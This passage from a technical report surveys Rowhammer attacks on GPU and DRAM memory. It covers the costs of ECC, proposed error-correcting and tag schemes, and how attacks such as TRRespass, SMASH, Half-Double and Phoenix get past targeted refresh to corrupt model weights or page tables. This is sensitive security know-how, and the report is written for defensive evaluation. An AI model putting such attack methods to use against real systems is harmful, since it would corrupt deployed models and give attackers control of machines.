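The one sixteenth of the card's memory that ECC uses can be a much larger share of the space left after loading the weights. On a 48 GB card with 24 GB of weights, ECC reduces the remaining space from 24 GB to 21 GB, or by an eighth. With 40 GB of weights, it reduces the space from 8 GB to 5 GB, or by more than a third.

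Less space also means smaller batches, which can reduce throughput further. Suppose each request in the 24 GB example has 1 GB of cached context and the card needs no other working space. Without ECC, the card can handle 24 requests at once and reads 48 GB for each round of tokens, so it can generate 384 tokens per second. With ECC, it can handle only 21 requests and transfers about 47.8 GB per round, including check bits, so it can generate about 337 tokens per second. Throughput falls by 12%, about twice the loss from bandwidth alone.

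### Slower service, crashes and damaged models

Slowdowns and outages both reduce the work a GPU gets done, so an operator can compare them by the hours lost. Lin and colleagues note in GPUThor that a cloud GPU can take up to 20 minutes to recover from an uncorrectable error. A card that runs 10% slower loses the equivalent of 2.4 hours a day, about as much as seven 20-minute outages. A card that runs 3% slower loses about 43 minutes a day, or roughly two outages.

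That comparison makes ECC look expensive and gives some cloud providers and customers a reason to leave it off. But ECC's main benefit is preventing silent damage, not outages. It can even cause more outages, because it stops the GPU after errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Silent damage does more harm the longer it lasts. An operator would probably soon notice and reload a classifier whose accuracy had dropped to almost zero, but a smaller loss could continue until the next restart.

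Enabling ECC can reveal memory errors. In the forum thread *Impact of enabling ECC on power and performance*, an operator's card had been producing wrong results with ECC off. When the operator turned ECC on, the card reported a series of double-bit errors, and the operator decided to enable ECC on the other cards too. No one in the thread attributes the errors to an attack, but a card with ECC off would give just as little warning of hammering.

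We can calculate how many incidents ECC must prevent to justify its slowdown without knowing how often damage occurs. Over a year of continuous use, each card loses 876 hours of work at a 10% slowdown and 263 hours at 3%. Suppose a damaged model produces worthless answers for 30 days, or 720 hours, before anyone notices. ECC then saves as much work as it loses if it prevents one such incident every ten months at a 10% slowdown, or one every two years and nine months at 3%. If wrong answers also do harm, such as bad decisions or lost customers, ECC is worthwhile even if it prevents fewer incidents.

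Splitting a model across several cards also strengthens the case for ECC. With eight cards, a flip on any one can corrupt their shared output. Each incident then wastes eight times as many card-hours, so ECC breaks even at one-eighth the incident rate per card.

A persistent attacker can also use up the spare memory rows on an Ampere GPU with ECC. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. The spares run out after nine such errors in one bank or 512 across the whole card, and the card can then be returned as defective. At GPUThor's rate of about one uncorrectable error an hour, an attacker who targeted one bank could use up its spares in less than a day, if each error occurred in a different row.

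## Could the check bits protect model weights better?

GPUThor got past ECC on an A6000 by flipping two or three bits in the same small block. Designers could make that harder by using longer code words, spreading each code word over several chips, or concentrating protection on the bits that matter most. They could also replace some check bits with a cryptographic tag that an attacker can't forge. Many servers already spread code words over several chips, but for GPU memory all of these ideas are still proposals or simulations, and several have been tested only against random errors.

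### Check bits hidden in small weights

SECDED check bits normally take extra memory. Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, stored them inside the weights instead. An 8-bit weight can range from −128 to 127, but in the nine image classifiers they examined, more than 99.7% of weights had a magnitude below 64. The top two bits of such a weight are always the same (12 is 00001100 and −12 is 11110100), so the second bit carries no information.

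Their method treats eight weights as one 64-bit code word. It stores a check bit in the second bit of each of the first seven weights, which leaves 57 bits of data. Seven check bits are just enough for SECDED on a word of this length. When the hardware reads the word, it decodes it and then copies the sign bit of each of these seven weights over the check bit beside it. The eighth weight keeps all its bits, so it can be large.

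In an ordinary model, large weights can occur anywhere in the block. The team therefore retrains the model and, after each step, clips any large weight in the first seven positions to 63 or −64. The accuracy of SqueezeNet, a small classifier, fell from 57.0% to 11.5% after the first clipping, then recovered to 57.1% after about four passes through the training data.

The team then flipped random bits in software. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. Small negative numbers are noise.

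| Model | Bits flipped | No protection | In-place ECC | Ordinary SECDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| VGG16 | 1 in 1,000 | 21.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| ResNet18 | 1 in 1,000 | 72.96 | 2.96 | 2.80 |
| SqueezeNet | 1 in 10,000 | 9.39 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| SqueezeNet | 1 in 1,000 | 64.83 | 5.19 | 5.37 |

The remaining losses come from words with two or more flips. At one flip in 1,000 bits, SqueezeNet would have about 290 such words out of 150,000.

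The in-place code matches the usual 72-bit SECDED code against one or two flips but is weaker against three or four, although Guan and colleagues describe the protection as equal. With seven check bits, an odd number of flips can produce only 64 different syndromes, and single flips of the word's 64 bits use all of them. The in-place decoder therefore miscorrects every three-flip pattern, as in the earlier eight-bit example, whereas the 72-bit code detects about 44% of them. An attacker with any three weak cells in one word can get wrong data through. The in-place decoder also misses about 1.6% of four-flip patterns, twice the share for the 72-bit code.

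The method also protects only 8-bit weights retrained for it. Page tables and program code have no spare bits, and GPUBreach attacked both, so a GPU would still need another error-correcting code for the rest of its memory.

### Longer code words

A long code word corrects errors more reliably than many short ones with about the same proportion of check bits. Suppose one bit in 1,000 is wrong. A 36-byte Reed–Solomon word with four check bytes has about 0.3 wrong bytes on average and can repair two. It fails about three times in 1,000. A word with 2 kilobytes of data and 114 two-byte check symbols has about 18 wrong symbols on average and can repair 57. The number of wrong symbols in a word this long rarely rises that far above the average. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *REACH*, put the longer word's chance of failure at about 3 in 100 trillion.

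This long code word makes small accesses inefficient. A GPU reads memory in 32-byte blocks, and the code word has 64 data blocks and eight check blocks. To change one data block, a simple controller reads all 72 blocks, then writes the new data block and eight new check blocks. That takes 81 transfers instead of one.

Running a language model rarely requires such writes. To generate one token with about 8,000 tokens of context, Qwen3-32B reads 64 GB of weights and 2 GB of cached context, and writes only 262 kilobytes. The GPU reads weights in long runs, so it can fetch a whole code word at once and use all the data in it. The check blocks then add eight transfers to every 64.

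*REACH* is the third version of a design from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM. All three versions add a quick check to every 32-byte block, so most small reads don't involve the long code. The first version, from Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, used a two-byte checksum. If the checksum failed on a scattered read, the controller had to fetch the whole code word. The team simulated this version on DeepSeek R1, a large language model, with one wrong bit in 1,000:

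| Scattered accesses | Tokens per second, 64-byte code words | Tokens per second, 2-kilobyte code words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.90 | 18.05 |
| 2% | 13.85 | 14.26 |
| 10% | 13.64 | 7.31 |

Later versions replaced the checksum with a short code that can repair up to two wrong bytes by itself. In the 2026 version, this code has six check bytes and always rejects a block with three or four wrong bytes. The controller then reads the other 71 blocks and rebuilds the rejected one with the long code. Because the controller knows which block is bad, it doesn't need the large circuit that searches a long code word for errors. The team estimates that this cuts the controller's area by 56% and its power by 58% compared with using the long code alone.

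Small writes also require fewer transfers. The code is linear, so the controller can calculate the change in the check bits from the change in the data. It reads the old data block, then writes the new one and eight check blocks, making ten transfers in total. If it doesn't already have the old check blocks, it must read those too, bringing the total to 18.

The three versions report similar speeds at one wrong bit in 1,000, but they use different baselines:

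| Version | Quick check on 32 bytes | Speed kept | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2-byte checksum | 78% | same design without errors |
| December 2025 | 4-byte code | 79% | on-die ECC without errors |
| September 2026 | 6-byte code | 80% | same design without errors |

The December version, *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), set a target of no more than one decoding failure per billion tokens. In its model, ordinary on-die ECC met that target only when no more than about one bit in 10 million was wrong.

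The 2026 design needs 95 GB of physical memory to hold 71 GB of data, and it won't work with existing HBM because it needs chips with extra storage and different signalling. It is meant to make HBM cheaper by accepting chips with more errors. Xie and colleagues calculate that this pays off only if the chips cost at least 25% less to make.

### Long codes against hammering

None of the three studies modelled an attacker. Hammering concentrates errors, so a low average flip rate can overstate the safety margin. On the A5000, the worst card in GPUThor, only about one bit in 23,000 flipped, but in the worst row that Olgun and colleagues found in HBM2, 3% of bits flipped. That rate would mean about nine flips in each 32-byte block with its six check bytes. The 2026 study varied how tightly errors cluster. With the same average number of errors, strong clustering raised the chance that a code word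 has too many bad blocks from about two in ten billion to one in 220.

The layout would limit this clustering. In the 2026 simulation, each code word's 72 blocks are in 72 different memory channels, each with its own rows. Hammering in one channel can damage many code words, but only one block of each. The long code can rebuild seven blocks, so the attacker would have to damage at least eight blocks of the same code word, in eight channels, to cause an uncorrectable error.

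The long code doesn't prevent silent errors, because it never checks a block that the short code has wrongly accepted. The short code can make this mistake only if at least five bytes are wrong. Xie and colleagues tried eight million random patterns of five to twelve flips, and the short code accepted wrong data once.

An attacker can do better than flipping bits at random. Suppose a block has nine weak cells in different bytes, and the attacker can choose which ones flip by controlling the data in neighbouring rows, as was partly possible in ECCploit. There are 256 combinations of five or more flips. If one combination in eight million gets past the code, about one such block in 30,000 has a combination that works. Blocks with so many weak cells are probably rare, and the resulting change also has to damage the model. This protection is far better than SECDED's, but much weaker than the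 strength of the 2-kilobyte code suggests.

### Protecting only the most important bits

Xie and colleagues also considered leaving some bits unprotected. In the July 2025 study, they flipped random bits in three language models that use BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. When one in 1,000 exponent bits was wrong, the worst-affected model kept only 38% of its normal score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At the same error rate, every model kept at least 84% of its score when the errors were only in the sign bits, and at least 94% when they were only in the mantissa.

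They therefore propose protecting only the exponents, which make up half of the bits. The memory would store bits from the same position in many weights together, so that the controller could apply the codes only to the blocks that hold exponent bits. In the December version, this raised the speed of Llama 3.1 8B from 110 to 123 tokens per second. The model kept 97.3% of its normal score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, with one wrong bit in 10,000, and 95.3% with one in 1,000.

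An attacker could change the unprotected half of the bits as easily as with ECC off. Flipping a sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5, as flipping the top bit did in the earlier 8-bit example. DeepHammer ruined 8-bit classifiers with at most 24 chosen flips, but a top-bit flip in that format also changes small weights by a large amount, whereas a sign flip changes them only slightly. The random tests don't measure how many chosen sign flips would ruin a BF16 model, because they flipped signs without regard to which weights mattered. At a rate of one in 1,000, they flipped about eight million signs in an 8-billion-weight model.

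Protecting the sign bit too would close the most obvious gap, but would mean protecting nine bits in 16 instead of eight. Integer weights have no such clear line between the bits to protect and the bits to leave unprotected. If a designer protects only the top bit of an 8-bit weight, flipping the next bit can still change the weight by 64 steps, half as much as flipping the top bit would. A targeted attack would then need more flips or different ones.

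### Chipkill-class codes on GPUs

In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues recommend stronger codes such as chipkill for GPUs but don't propose a specific design. They warn that such codes could take more memory and bandwidth than today's ECC. The server layout with two check chips for every 16 data chips has an overhead of 12.5%, twice that of the A6000's code.

It would also change how a GPU reads memory. The chips on a server module work together on every access, whereas a GPU's memory channels work independently. In the December 2025 paper, Xie and colleagues argue that this makes chipkill-style schemes incompatible with HBM. A GPU could build code words from blocks in several channels, but then a small read would involve all of them. As with other long code words, the overhead would be small for weights and much larger for scattered data.

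Such a layout might resist hammering better on a GPU than on a server. On a server module, hammering one pair of aggressor rows can cause errors in several chips at once. On a GPU, where the channels are independent, the attacker would have to hammer each channel separately and find weak cells that belong to the same code word. This would slow an attack but not rule it out, because GPUs can access many channels in parallel.

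### A tag the attacker can't compute

Every code described so far follows fixed rules. An attacker who learns them can work out which flips will get past the check, as ECCploit and ECC.fail both did. *SafeGuard* (Fakhrzadehgan, Patt and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a message authentication code, a short tag that the memory controller computes from the data, their address and a secret key. The controller chooses a new random key each time the system starts. If any of the data change, the recomputed tag will almost certainly differ from the stored one, and an attacker without the key can't predict it.

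The tag fits in the check bits that server memory already has. A 64-byte cache line comes with 64 of them, which ordinary SECDED divides into eight separate codes. SafeGuard uses ten to correct a single flip anywhere in the line, eight to recover from a faulty data pin, and the other 46 for the tag. A damaged line has about one chance in 70 trillion of matching its tag, regardless of how many bits flipped or where.

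Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues rejected ordinary checksums because an attacker can work out which changes leave the checksum unchanged. The July 2025 HBM design has this weakness for scattered reads, which return data as soon as the checksum passes. Sequential reads always go through the long code in that design.

A second version of SafeGuard can repair a failed chip, using a 32-bit tag and 32 bits of parity. If the tag doesn't match, the controller rebuilds each chip's data in turn and rechecks the tag each time. This should stop the attack in ECC.fail, in which Intel's decoder treated flips in two chips as a fault in a third. SafeGuard would reject that wrong repair unless the tag happened to match.

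Wrong data can still match a 32-bit tag by chance, with odds of one in 4.3 billion. If a chip were permanently broken, every read would start with wrong data, and some would pass the check within a minute. SafeGuard therefore records which chip failed and rebuilds its data before checking the tag.

In simulations of a four-core processor, the 46-bit version slowed programs by 0.7% on average and 3.6% at worst, and it needed no extra memory. It was also about as reliable as SECDED over seven simulated years of natural faults.

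Hammering would cause more uncorrectable errors with SafeGuard, which corrects one flip per 64 bytes, than with SECDED, which corrects one per eight bytes. The five modules with the most usable pairs in ECC.fail averaged about 132 flips per row. If those flips were scattered at random, about 35 of the row's 128 64-byte cache lines would have at least two flips, too many for SafeGuard to correct. An attacker could easily crash the server but could hardly ever pass wrong data to a program.

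### Repairing weights by search or from disk

*CSI:Rowhammer*, by Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues, describes a design meant to avoid most of those crashes. It splits the same 64 check bits into a 56-bit tag and eight parity bits. If the tag doesn't match, the memory controller tries flipping each bit in turn until it does, which takes less than 20 nanoseconds on average for a single flip. If more than one bit has flipped, the operating system takes over the search, using the parity bits to narrow down where the errors are.

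The search time grows steeply with the number of flips. For a 32-byte block on DDR5 with an AMD processor, the team estimates about 0.3 seconds for five flips, 14 seconds for six, ten minutes for seven and nearly seven hours for eight. An administrator can limit the search and have the system stop the affected program instead.

Model weights can be repaired much more quickly. If the damaged page is an unmodified copy of a file, the operating system discards it and reads it from disk again, no matter how many bits flipped. The weight file that DeepHammer attacked in the page cache was such a copy. With CSI:Rowhammer, the server would detect the damage on the next read and replace the page without restarting the model.

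In a simulated computer running Linux, the design's average slowdown was below 0.75%, and the worst was 4.2%. Juffinger and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can flip two bits every 128 milliseconds would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing even one wrong block with a matching tag after a year of continuous hammering. They acknowledge that an attacker could still cause enough errors to make the machine unusable.

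### Fitting a tag into GPU memory

Both tag designs are for CPUs, and a GPU has less room for check bits. The A6000 appears to store 16 check bits for every 32 bytes of data, too few for a 46-bit tag. Combining four 32-byte blocks would give 64 check bits, enough for an 11-bit code that corrects one flip and a 53-bit tag, but the controller would have to read all 128 bytes to check any part of them. That would make little difference when the GPU reads weights in order, but it could quadruple the memory traffic for scattered reads. Lin and colleagues list memory tags among the defences that could stop their attack, but note that the overheads of hardware defences on GPUs are largely unexplored.

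The GPU would also have to hold back data until it had checked the tag. With a delay like the A6000's ten milliseconds, which GPUThor exploited, a tag would detect the errors but not prevent the attack. Waiting for the tag would add a little time to each read, but GPUs usually hide such delays well by switching to other work.

A tag on all of GPU memory would protect page tables as well as weights, so hammering could no longer give an attacker undetected write access to a model. The tag wouldn't help against someone who gained that access another way, such as through a software flaw, because the controller would compute a valid tag for whatever they wrote.

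## How much do faster refresh and targeted refresh help?

Refreshing a memory row early enough prevents bit flips, which error correction can only deal with after they happen. The memory system can refresh every row more often, or it can use target row refresh (TRR), which is meant to identify the rows an attacker is repeatedly accessing and refresh only their neighbours. Faster refresh alone can't protect today's memory without unacceptable overhead. TRR has far less overhead and has made attacks harder, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

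### How often would every row need a refresh?

After a memory bank opens one row, it needs a minimum time before it can open another. This is the row cycle time, $t_{RC}$, and Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, put it at about 45 nanoseconds for most DDR4 modules. The number of activations that fit into a refresh window of length $W$ is therefore at most

$$N=\frac{W}{t_{RC}}.$$

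DDR4's 64-millisecond refresh window allows about 1.4 million activations, and DDR5's 32-millisecond window about 710,000. To be safe, a row must be refreshed before its neighbours' activations reach the Rowhammer threshold, which is around 12,000 in some recent memory, including that of the A6000 in GPUHammer. In *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms*, Hassan, Tuğrul and colleagues (2021) measured three DDR4 modules that flipped after 6,000 to 7,000 activations of each of two aggressor rows, or 12,000 to 14,000 in total. DDR5's window allows about 60 times as many activations as a threshold of 12,000, so it would have to be about 60 times shorter.

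Memory can't refresh that fast, because each refresh command takes time. On DDR5, the controller normally sends one command every 3.9 microseconds and has to wait while the chip carries it out. If a command takes 300 nanoseconds, a plausible figure for DDR5, the share of time lost is

$$\frac{\text{command duration}}{\text{refresh interval}}=\frac{300}{3{,}900}\approx 7.7\%.$$

At 60 times the normal refresh rate, a new command would be due every 65 nanoseconds, long before the previous one had finished. The table shows the effects of lower rates, assuming each command blocks the whole memory.

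| Refresh rate | Interval between commands | Time lost to refresh | Activations possible between two refreshes of a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 3.9 µs | 7.7% | 655,000 |
| doubled | 1.95 µs | 15% | 300,000 |
| tripled | 1.3 µs | 23% | 182,000 |
| 10 times | 0.39 µs | 77% | 16,000 |
| 13 times | 0.3 µs | 100% | none |

Refreshing every row once takes about 8,200 commands, or 2.5 milliseconds. An attacker can make 12,000 activations in 0.54 milliseconds. To keep every row below that threshold, the memory would have to refresh for 2.5 milliseconds after every 0.54 milliseconds of use. It would refresh about 11 times as often as normal, and programs could use it only 18% of the time.

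Hassan and colleagues found that one manufacturer's DDR4 chips refresh more rows with each command than the standard requires, so they refresh every row about every 29 milliseconds instead of every 64. That is still much too slow for the DDR4 module that Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues hammered on a test board in *Half-Double*, where the first bits flipped after 1.2 milliseconds.

When Rowhammer became known, many computer makers first responded by doubling the refresh rate. Even then this was too little, because the threshold measured in DDR3 was 139,000 activations and doubled refresh still left an attacker time for about five times that many.

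### How targeted refresh works

TRR needs far fewer extra refreshes because it targets the rows at risk. Frigo and colleagues divide it into two parts: a sampler, which records the rows that appear to be aggressors, and an inhibitor, which refreshes the rows beside them. In current memory, both parts are inside the chip. The inhibitor works during ordinary refresh commands, when the controller has to leave the memory idle anyway. TRR therefore adds almost no delay, but the chip can refresh only a limited number of extra rows at a time.

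Intel had earlier put a version called pTRR in some of its memory controllers. It read the manufacturer's stated limit on how many activations a row could withstand, which was stored on the module, and refreshed the neighbours of rows that exceeded it. Of the seven Intel processors that Frigo and colleagues tested, one used pTRR, one doubled the refresh rate and five did neither. On most of the 42 DDR4 modules they collected, the limit was listed as "unlimited", which amounts to a claim that Rowhammer can't affect them. Most of these machines therefore relied entirely on TRR circuits for protection, and the manufacturers had not published the designs of those circuits.

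A chip has enough time for the refreshes it needs, provided it can identify the right rows. With a threshold of 12,000, it has to refresh a victim row before each of the two rows beside it reaches 6,000 activations. DDR4 memory has time for about 173 activations between refresh commands. If every activation goes to an aggressor row, one aggressor will reach 6,000 about every 35 commands on average, however many rows share the activations. The chips that Hassan and colleagues studied carried out a targeted refresh once every 2 to 17 commands, which is more often than this average requires. An attacker could still bring many rows close to the limit so that they all needed a refresh at once. The attacks on TRR have mostly succeeded by making the chip use its targeted refreshes on the wrong rows.

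### Small trackers

TRR stopped the older attacks. Frigo and colleagues tried the standard DDR3 methods on their 42 modules and found no flips. They then examined two modules closely and found that one could track four rows at a time and the other six. If an attacker hammers more rows than that, some go unrecorded and their neighbours get no early refresh.

The extra rows use up activations, but an attacker can make 1.4 million in one window, enough to activate 28 rows 50,000 times each. The team's program searched automatically for ways past TRR and caused flips on 13 of the 42 modules and 5 of 13 mobile phones.

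Doubling the refresh rate should help more with targeted refresh (TRR) than without it, because it shortens the time between regular refreshes and gives the chip twice as many chances to do a targeted refresh. Three of the modules still had bit flips at the doubled rate.

The other 29 modules showed no flips, but Frigo and colleagues warned that a better search might find some. A year later, Hassan and colleagues caused flips in all 45 DDR4 modules they tested, which came from the same three manufacturers and dated from 2016 to 2020.

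Their method revealed how each TRR circuit chose rows. They first looked for rows that reliably lost data after a known time without refresh. They left such a row alone for half of that time, hammered a row beside it, sent a refresh command and waited for the other half. If the data survived, and no ordinary refresh of the row was due, the chip must have given it a targeted refresh. By repeating this with different rows and numbers of activations, they worked out three designs:

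- The first manufacturer's chips counted activations for up to 16 rows in each bank. When a new row needed a place, the row with the lowest count lost its own.
- The second manufacturer's chips stored a single row, chosen by sampling, and each new sample replaced the last. In most versions, all the banks in a chip shared that one place.
- The third manufacturer's chips chose only among rows activated soon after the previous targeted refresh.

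Someone who knows these rules can make the chip refresh the neighbours of harmless decoy rows. This attack caused at least one flip in 99.9% of rows on the most vulnerable modules, but in only 1% of rows on the most resistant one. It also caused up to seven flips in a single eight-byte word, while SECDED is only certain to detect up to two. A server that relies on TRR to keep flips rare and on ECC to repair the few that remain can therefore lose both protections to the same attack.

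### Predictable timing

Overloading the tracker isn't always enough to cause flips. In *SMASH*, de Ridder, Frigo and colleagues (2021) sent the same number of memory requests in the same time in two different orders, and only one order caused flips. The samplers on these chips tended to record activations at the same points after each refresh command. An attacker who synchronises requests with the refresh commands can make the sampler record the same rows every time and miss the ones causing the flips.

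de Ridder and colleagues used this to attack DDR4 computers through JavaScript, the language that web pages use to run code in a browser. Their web page took full control of Firefox in 15 minutes on average. Until then, it was unclear whether anything less than an ordinary program running on the machine could get past TRR.

The next attack, Blacksmith, hammered different rows at different rates. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022) report in *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* that this was much more effective on DDR4 than hammering every row equally often. A sampler that samples at regular intervals has a fair chance of recording each row in a steady cycle, but an uneven pattern can include rows that are rarely active at those moments.

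In 2024, an attack called ZenHammer extended these results to AMD's Zen processors, where earlier attacks had not caused flips. The researchers worked out how the processors assign addresses to memory rows, and caused flips on seven of ten DDR4 modules. The earlier lack of flips on AMD machines was therefore little evidence that the memory itself was resistant.

More randomness would make a sampler harder to avoid. Google, which has funded some of this research, argues that TRR already uses some randomness, but not enough to withstand an attacker who has studied it.

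### Refreshes that help the attacker

The Half-Double attack would work even if TRR identified every aggressor correctly. A chip refreshes a row by opening it, as it does for a read, so a targeted refresh protects the row beside an aggressor but slightly disturbs the next row out.

Kogler and colleagues hammered rows two places away from the victim. TRR responded by refreshing the rows in between, and those refreshes added enough disturbance to flip bits in the victim. On the test board, where the team imitated TRR's refreshes, a few hundred activations of the adjacent rows were enough to flip bits when the team also hammered the rows beyond them. Hammering the adjacent rows alone took at least 18,000 activations. Hammering the more distant rows alone took about 4 million, several times as many as fit into a refresh window.

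The team tested ten consumer systems and reported flips on five, all with LPDDR4x memory. On one Chromebook, the methods from *TRRespass* caused no flips, while Half-Double caused 956 in the same time. A complete attack on recent Chromebooks, whose memory had both TRR and ECC, took less than 45 minutes on average to gain control of the system.

Refreshing more often therefore doesn't always make TRR safer. In the team's experiments, more refreshes of the adjacent rows caused more flips in the victim. Chips can refresh two rows on each side of an aggressor instead of one, as some chips in Hassan and colleagues' study did. This protects the victim in Half-Double, but each added refresh also disturbs a row further out, though more weakly.

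### Phoenix on DDR5

DDR5 at first seemed much more resistant than DDR4. The ZenHammer team tested ten DDR5 modules and found flips on only one, though that module had about 42,000 in 256 megabytes. Gloor and colleagues found that DDR5's cells are no stronger than DDR4's, so the improvement seemed to come from better TRR.

In Phoenix, Marazzi and colleagues worked out how TRR operates in DDR5 chips from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer. They found that these chips stop sampling activations far less often than DDR4 chips do. The gaps in sampling are spread over many refresh intervals, so an attacker has to stay in step with thousands of refresh commands. If the attacking program misses a single command, all its later activations fall at the wrong time. No earlier method could stay synchronised for long enough, but Phoenix detects when it has missed a refresh command and adjusts its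 timing.

The attack worked on all 15 modules, which dated from 2021 to 2024. On a desktop computer, the team went from an ordinary user account to root access in as little as 109 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* gives a time of 5 minutes and 19 seconds, which may be an average.

Tom's Hardware also reports that attacks using the flips succeeded in 100% of cases against page tables, 73% against the login keys of another virtual machine, and 33% against sudo, the Linux program that grants administrator rights. These rates match 15, 11 and 5 of the 15 modules, so they probably show how many modules had suitable flips, not how often an attempt worked. As with the GPU attacks, the page-table result matters most for stored weights.

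The tests covered only SK Hynix memory, in machines with AMD Zen 4 processors. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, the team tested no other manufacturers' memory because working out each TRR design takes so much effort, and it warned against assuming that those modules are safe. The demonstration used a desktop computer, so it does not show how well Phoenix would work against a server whose memory controller adds its own ECC.

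Manufacturers can't fix TRR in modules they have already sold. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, expect these modules to remain vulnerable for many years and recommend tripling the refresh rate. Tripling it stopped Phoenix from causing any flips on their test systems, but slowed SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of processor benchmarks, by 8.4%.

### Why tripled refresh was enough

Tripling the refresh rate seems far too weak a defence, according to the earlier calculation. The DDR5 modules that Gloor and colleagues measured had their first bit flips after 32,000 activations in total. Tripled refresh still leaves time for 182,000 activations, more than five times as many as an attacker would need if SK Hynix cells are similar.

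But that calculation assumes that the attacker can use every activation, which is only true if TRR does nothing. Phoenix can cause bit flips only by using the gaps in TRR's sampling. At the normal refresh rate, 32,000 activations are about 5% of those possible between two refreshes of a row, and at the tripled rate they are about 18%.

Suppose the gaps let an attacker use 10% of the possible activations. At the normal refresh rate, that is about 65,000, twice the number needed to flip a bit. At triple the rate, it is only 18,000, which is too few. Faster refresh shortens each gap without increasing the gaps' share of the window, because the chip's sampling follows the refresh commands.

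Tripled refresh therefore works only together with TRR. In this example, it would fail if an attack could use 20% of the activations or if the module's threshold were half as high. Doubled refresh had the same weakness on DDR4, where Frigo and colleagues found enough usable activations in their search to defeat it on three modules.

The slowdown also depends on the program. In the earlier example, tripling the refresh rate raises the time lost to refresh from about 8% to 23%, which reduces the memory's usable bandwidth by a sixth. The SPEC programs slowed by half as much because they spend much of their time on calculation. A language model that generates text on a CPU for one user at a time spends most of its time reading weights, so it could lose close to a sixth of its speed.

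Owners of ordinary computers can sometimes change the refresh interval in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. AMD has also released BIOS updates for desktop and laptop systems in response to Phoenix. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers had not been able to check whether the updates work before publishing. Customers who rent servers usually can't change such settings and depend on the cloud provider.

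### What can a GPU owner change?

A GPU owner has even less control. NVIDIA's standard driver tools let an administrator turn ECC on or off on many cards, but not change the refresh rate. The GPU's firmware and memory controller set that rate, so in practice only the manufacturer can change it.

A higher refresh rate might not be enough on the A6000 anyway. If its row cycle time is also close to 45 nanoseconds, its 23-millisecond refresh window has time for about 510,000 activations, or 40 times the number that flipped GPUHammer's most sensitive cell. As on DDR5, an increase of less than about 40-fold could work only by reducing what an attacker can do without triggering TRR.

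GPUHammer activated the aggressor rows only slightly more often than it needed to flip bits, so tripling the refresh rate might well have stopped it. But GPUThor, the later attack by Lin and colleagues, activated them 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer. If tripling the refresh rate cut GPUThor's activations per refresh window to a third, it would still have about twice as many as GPUHammer had when it flipped bits at the normal rate. The change in timing could disrupt GPUThor in other ways, but only a test on a card with adjustable refresh could show that.

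## Does counting every row activation close the gap?

Targeted refresh fails because the chip tracks only a few rows and has little time to refresh their neighbours. Two newer features of the memory standards address these limits. Refresh management (RFM) gives the chip extra time for these refreshes, and per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter. In theory, PRAC could stop hammering even in memory 50 times as sensitive as today's. But it slows memory down, and little of the memory in use at the end of 2026 appears to have it.

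### Extra time for refreshes

With RFM, the memory controller keeps a counter for each bank and adds one whenever it opens a row there. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two limits for this counter in *Not so Refreshing*. At the lower limit, the controller can send an RFM command, which gives the chip time to refresh rows that seem at risk and reduces the counter by a fixed amount. The controller may postpone the command, but at the upper limit the bank accepts no more activations until an RFM command or an ordinary refresh lowers the counter.

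DDR5 modules store these limits in a small chip that the computer reads at startup. In the modules examined in *McSee* (Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues, 2025), a common lower limit was 80 activations, with an upper limit six times as high. A bank has time for about 70 activations between two refresh commands, so at this setting RFM gives the memory chip at most about one extra chance per refresh interval.

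The bank counter also doesn't show which rows the controller opened. Eighty activations could be one row opened 80 times or 80 rows opened once each, and the chip still has to choose which neighbours to refresh. Woo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QPRAC*, report that the best random-sampling designs can protect memory with a threshold of 1,700 activations if they do one targeted refresh per refresh interval. Four RFM commands per interval lower that threshold to 400. At a threshold of 250, the controller would have to send a command about every ten activations, reducing the activation rate by nearly 30%.

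### A counter in every row

JEDEC added PRAC to the DDR5 standard in 2024 as an optional feature. Qureshi and Qazi (2024), in *MOAT*, describe how it works:

1. Each row has extra cells that store a count. When the controller closes the row, the chip reads the count, adds one and writes it back.
2. If the count passes a level set by the manufacturer, the chip sends an alert to the controller.
3. The controller can continue normal work for up to 180 nanoseconds, long enough for three more activations. It needs this time to check what caused the alert, because the chip uses the same wire to report other errors.
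4. The controller then stops normal traffic and sends one, two or four RFM commands, each lasting 350 nanoseconds. During each command, the chip can refresh two rows on either side of an aggressor and reset the aggressor's counter.
5. Traffic resumes, and the chip must allow between one and four activations before it sends another alert.

*JENGA* (2026) explains that a row's counter also goes up when the chip refreshes that row during an RFM command. PRAC therefore counts the targeted refreshes that the Half-Double attack used to disturb rows further out.

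Exact counts would be a large improvement even without the alert. Qureshi and Qazi calculate that if a chip could treat only one aggressor every four refresh intervals, an attacker who raised many counts together could get one row to 2,195 activations. That is below the thresholds of 5,000 to 12,000 activations per aggressor that Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, cite for recent DDR5. If thresholds fall to a few hundred, the alert becomes necessary because it lets the chip request more time whenever several rows need treatment.

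### Activations after the alert

Suppose the alert level is 64 and an attacker repeatedly activates a single row. The 65th activation causes an alert. The attacker can fit three more into the next 180 nanoseconds, so the row reaches 68 activations before the chip refreshes its neighbours.

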